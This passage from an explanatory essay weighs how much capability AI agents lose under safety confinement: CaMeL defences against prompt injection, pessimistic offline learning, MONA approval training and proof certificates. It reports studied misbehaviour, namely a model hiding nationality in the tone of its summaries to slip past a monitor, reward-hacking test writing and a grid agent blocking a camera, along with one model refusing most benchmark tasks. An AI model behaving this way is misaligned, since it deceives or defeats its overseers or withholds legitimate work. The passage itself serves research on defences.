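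The usual test for such systems is *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks with 70 tools for simulated email, banking, messaging and travel. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under one coordinator and found that this did not make the tasks noticeably harder. They then ran five language models with and without an extended version of CaMeL, which also stops text from one agent's tools from reaching another agent as an instruction. They repeated the comparison on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as listing the sensors that could reveal an overheating compressor.

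| Language model | AgentDojo tasks solved without CaMeL (per cent) | With extended CaMeL | Industrial tasks solved without CaMeL (per cent) | With extended CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 52.6 | 88.4 | 67.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 24.7 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 50.9 | 24.6 |
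| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 7.2 | 64.3 | 26.8 | 2.1 |

The success rates have margins of error of 5 to 11 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because they resemble security tests. It solved 91.1 per cent of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4 per cent with it. No attack succeeded against the extended version with any model.

Most of the loss in capability comes from CaMeL itself. On the industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 points, and the extension lowered it by another 3.2.

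Under CaMeL, GPT-4.1 lost 54 points on the AgentDojo tasks and GPT-5.5 lost 21. GPT-5.5 still solved 66 per cent of the tasks, so programs written in advance can solve at least that many. GPT-4.1 solved only 25 per cent, so about 41 of its 54 lost points came from failing to write programs that would have worked. Similarly, designers' habits wasted more steel in British building frames than the code did. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a general trend of smaller losses in more capable models, though Fable 5's 20-point loss on the industrial tasks doesn't fit it well.

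The benefit can shrink as well. The attacks in this benchmark never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL would lose 21 points with no measured gain in security. But these attackers did not adapt to the model, and in larger competitions, attackers who did adapt have broken every leading model tested. CaMeL's protection also doesn't depend on how the next model behaves, because the boundary is built in.

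Most of the failures under CaMeL happened because the agent had committed to a program before seeing any data, and the data then required a step the program didn't contain. In some industrial tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the fixed program continued with that data.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) sorts web tasks by how much an agent can plan in advance. Some tasks need only an ordinary program. Others have fixed steps but need a language model to interpret text, for example to decide whether a review is favourable. In the remaining tasks, the steps depend on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to find the boss's latest email and do whatever it says, no program written in advance can contain the right steps. The hospital's plan needs only fixed steps, while much of the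 founder's work is reacting to what other people write.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) recommends settling the program in advance whenever the request determines the steps, but accepts that other agents still have a role. *Kaer* (2026) offers a compromise for plans that go wrong midway. An agent may report a problem only in terms from a fixed list, such as "file missing", and each term permits a limited set of repairs. If the list has 20 terms with five repairs each, a hostile agent can cause at most 100 different changes at a time. The repaired plan must also satisfy every policy that applied to the original, unless the user authorizes an exception.

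### Staying where there are data

Offline reinforcement learning offers a theory of how much capability an AI loses when it is confined to precedent. In this branch of machine learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) from records of past decisions, without trying any actions itself. Researchers developed it for fields such as medicine, where an experiment can hurt someone.

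A pessimistic learner marks down each action according to how uncertain its estimated value is, then picks the action with the best remaining score. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a limit on how much such a learner loses:

V*(x) − V^π(x) ≤ 2 Σₕ E*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)], summed over steps h = 1 to H

- x is the starting situation. V*(x) is the total reward the best policy would earn from there on average, and V^π(x) is what the learned policy earns. The left side is therefore the loss.
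- H is the number of steps, and sₕ and aₕ are the situation and the action at step h.
- Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) is an allowance for error in the estimated value of that action in that situation. It is large where records are scarce.
- E* is the average over the situations and actions that the *best* policy would lead to.
- The 2 is there because the estimate for the best action may be too low by Γ, and the learner then subtracts Γ again.

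The limit holds whenever every allowance is at least as large as the real error, and the learner can set the allowances so that this is very likely.

As a one-step example of the bound, suppose the hospital has three ways to convert a batch of records, and the hours each one saves vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 1. After a method has been used on N batches, an allowance of 3/√N covers the error in its average saving more than 99 per cent of the time.

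| Method | Batches tried | Average hours saved | Allowance Γ | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 100 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| C | 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

A learner that goes by the averages picks C because of one batch. A computer search through a million designs uses up a safety factor in the same way, by selecting for errors. The pessimistic learner picks B. B's true value is at least B's score, and B's score is at least that of the best method. The best method's score is at most 2Γ below its true value, so the pessimistic learner loses at most 0.6 hours per batch if B is the best method and at most 6 hours if C is. For a method D that nobody has tried, the allowance has no limit, so the guarantee does not limit the loss.

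The right side of the bound doesn't include the allowances for bad actions, so gaps in the data about those actions don't weaken the bound. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that, without pessimism, the usual guarantees need data that cover every policy the learner might choose. If a plan has ten steps with ten options at each, and every choice leads somewhere different, there are 10 billion plans to cover. A pessimistic learner can match any policy that the data cover well.

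Jiang and Xie measure coverage by a ratio. For each situation and action, they divide how often the policy would reach it by how often it appears in the data, and take the largest result. In their basic bound, the number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to this ratio. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent of trusted plans keeps the ratio at 100 or less if the data come from the same trusted plans. The ratio is infinite if the policy would try something absent from the data, such as the founder's untried idea.

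Pessimism itself causes little of the loss. For one well-studied class of problems, Jin and colleagues proved that no learner with the same data could do much better in general. Better results require new data, so somebody has to try method C on more batches and accept the failures. The proof assumes that the records describe the world the policy will act in, which may not be true if people respond to the new policy.

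### Steps that an overseer approves

A person can often recognize a good step without having thought of it, so approval in advance should be less restrictive than precedent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn such approval into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected future rewards

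The agent can therefore learn a first step whose only purpose is to make later rewards easier to get. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to maximize

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The agent gains nothing extra from a step that secretly prepares a trick unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea.

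In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. With MONA it scored lower in training, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back.

In a second experiment, a language model summarized a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers invented the applications so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and the nationality every time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same income and expenses more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect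 this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the nationality. If that is about 70 per cent, it gave up as much as 30 percentage points of accuracy, all of which depended on information the developers had told it not to use.

The third experiment used a small simulated grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole while monitored by a camera. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice. One that planned only a single step behaved well if the approval was accurate. As the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task, though even with large errors it got good results without cheating at some planning distances.

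Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions are beneficial. They argue that MONA can produce better-than-human results, but that the agent won't learn a strategy that is excellent for reasons the overseer can't see. Letting the overseer look at results first would remove that limit but also bring back the cheating. When they based approval in the loan task on the decisions that followed, the model hid the nationality again.

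The MONA paper advised against using the method on the systems of January 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. That advice predates the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into real organizations during tests. The paper's experiments show that the method can work, but they used small tasks that the researchers had designed to reward cheating, so they don't show how much capability an agent doing months of useful work would lose.

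### Three designs that surprised people

The standard example of a valuable choice outside precedent is move 37, which AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer would not have approved it. A quantilizer would also rarely play it if professionals almost never choose such moves.

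But strange ideas are safer to try in Go than in most fields, because the rules determine exactly who has won and a lost practice game harms nobody. When a founder's AI predicts huge profits from a plan that makes no sense to anyone, the plan may be brilliant or the prediction may be wrong, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't be relied on to tell which. We also can't tell from one famous move how much of its strength AlphaGo would have kept if its programmers had limited it to moves that professionals understood.

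Radio chips come closer to ordinary engineering. In a study published in December 2024, researchers led by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University used deep learning to design chips for wireless communication. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the system produced designs in hours that would take people weeks. Sengupta told The Engineer that the structures look random and that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, he later reported that prototypes had beaten the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. A rule that allowed only familiar, regular, symmetrical layouts would have excluded these designs.

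These are mostly the designers' own claims, but funders take the approach seriously. Princeton now leads an effort to automate the design of such chips, with a grant of nearly $10 million, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). Engineers can also measure how well a prototype transmits without understanding its layout. These measurements are an independent check on the search, but they cover only the temperatures, signals and manufacturing variations tested.

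An older experiment shows why that limit matters. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used simulated evolution to configure a chip with reprogrammable connections so that it could tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. A computer loaded each candidate circuit onto a real chip, measured its performance, and bred the next generation from the best. After thousands of generations, it had a circuit that worked without a clock, the regular pulse that coordinates most digital circuits. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) adds that some parts of the circuit looked unnecessary but turned out to be essential.

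The evolved circuit used physical properties of the silicon that designers normally ignore, because they can differ between two chips of the same model and change as a chip warms up. Selection favored circuits that worked on the one chip used for testing, so success there was little evidence that a circuit would work on another. A conventional design gives up whatever those properties offer, and in return the manufacturer can copy it a million times. If each candidate had been tested on ten chips at several temperatures, evolution would have had to produce a circuit that worked on all of them.

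### Precedent or certificate

An AI confined by precedent can use only plans that resemble ones that have worked. If it must instead provide a certificate, meaning evidence that a checker can confirm, it can use any plan that has one, however strange. The lower-bound theorem lets engineers approve designs for ductile frames this way. Requiring a certificate reduces the AI's capability only when a good plan has no certificate or has one that nobody can find.

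Mathematics shows how much novelty this kind of confinement can allow. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems without using Lean to check them, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten other problems, which had been open for at least a decade. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model also turned each argument into a Lean certificate. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the certificates contains "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

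No library of earlier proofs could have contained these solutions, since nobody had found them. OpenAI said finding a solution cost about $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems the model had failed to solve at that price. This omission makes it hard to judge how capable the model is, but it doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

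A large search defeats safety factors but not a reliable proof checker. If a human reviewer wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, a system that submits a million bad proofs will get about 1,000 accepted. A checker that makes no mistakes will accept none, however long the search. Real checkers can have bugs that a long search might find, which is a good reason to keep the checker small.

Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. Verified software has the same weakness. If the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Once the specification also requires the output to contain exactly the original items, any program that meets it sorts the list, including one that uses a method nobody has seen before.

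For most plans outside mathematics and software, people can't write a complete specification or can't test a plan against it safely.

| Plan | Is there an exact test of success? | Can someone apply it before the plan does harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Yes, the rules of logic | Yes, a program checks every step |
| Strategy for Go | Yes, the rules decide who wins | Yes, in practice games |
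| Radio chip | Mostly, through bandwidth, power and efficiency | Yes, on prototypes, for the conditions tested |
| Moving hospital records | Mostly, but the meaning of an empty box can change | Largely, on a copy of the data |
| Founding a company | No, because profit leaves out much that the owner cares about | Only in part, because customers and rivals react to the real thing |

A proof involves only objects that mathematicians have defined, so nothing outside the definitions can affect it. But a plan to win over a supplier depends on what the supplier believes, and no checker has an accurate model of that. A better theorem prover would not help, because it would still lack the necessary description of the world.

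An owner can still ask for certificates for parts of a plan. The founder's AI could prove that it will stay within its budget and that no customer's data will leave the company's server. Within those limits it could try pricing schemes that no library contains, so the owner would give up much less capability than by insisting on tested business steps. However, a mistake that costs little to make could still do great damage.
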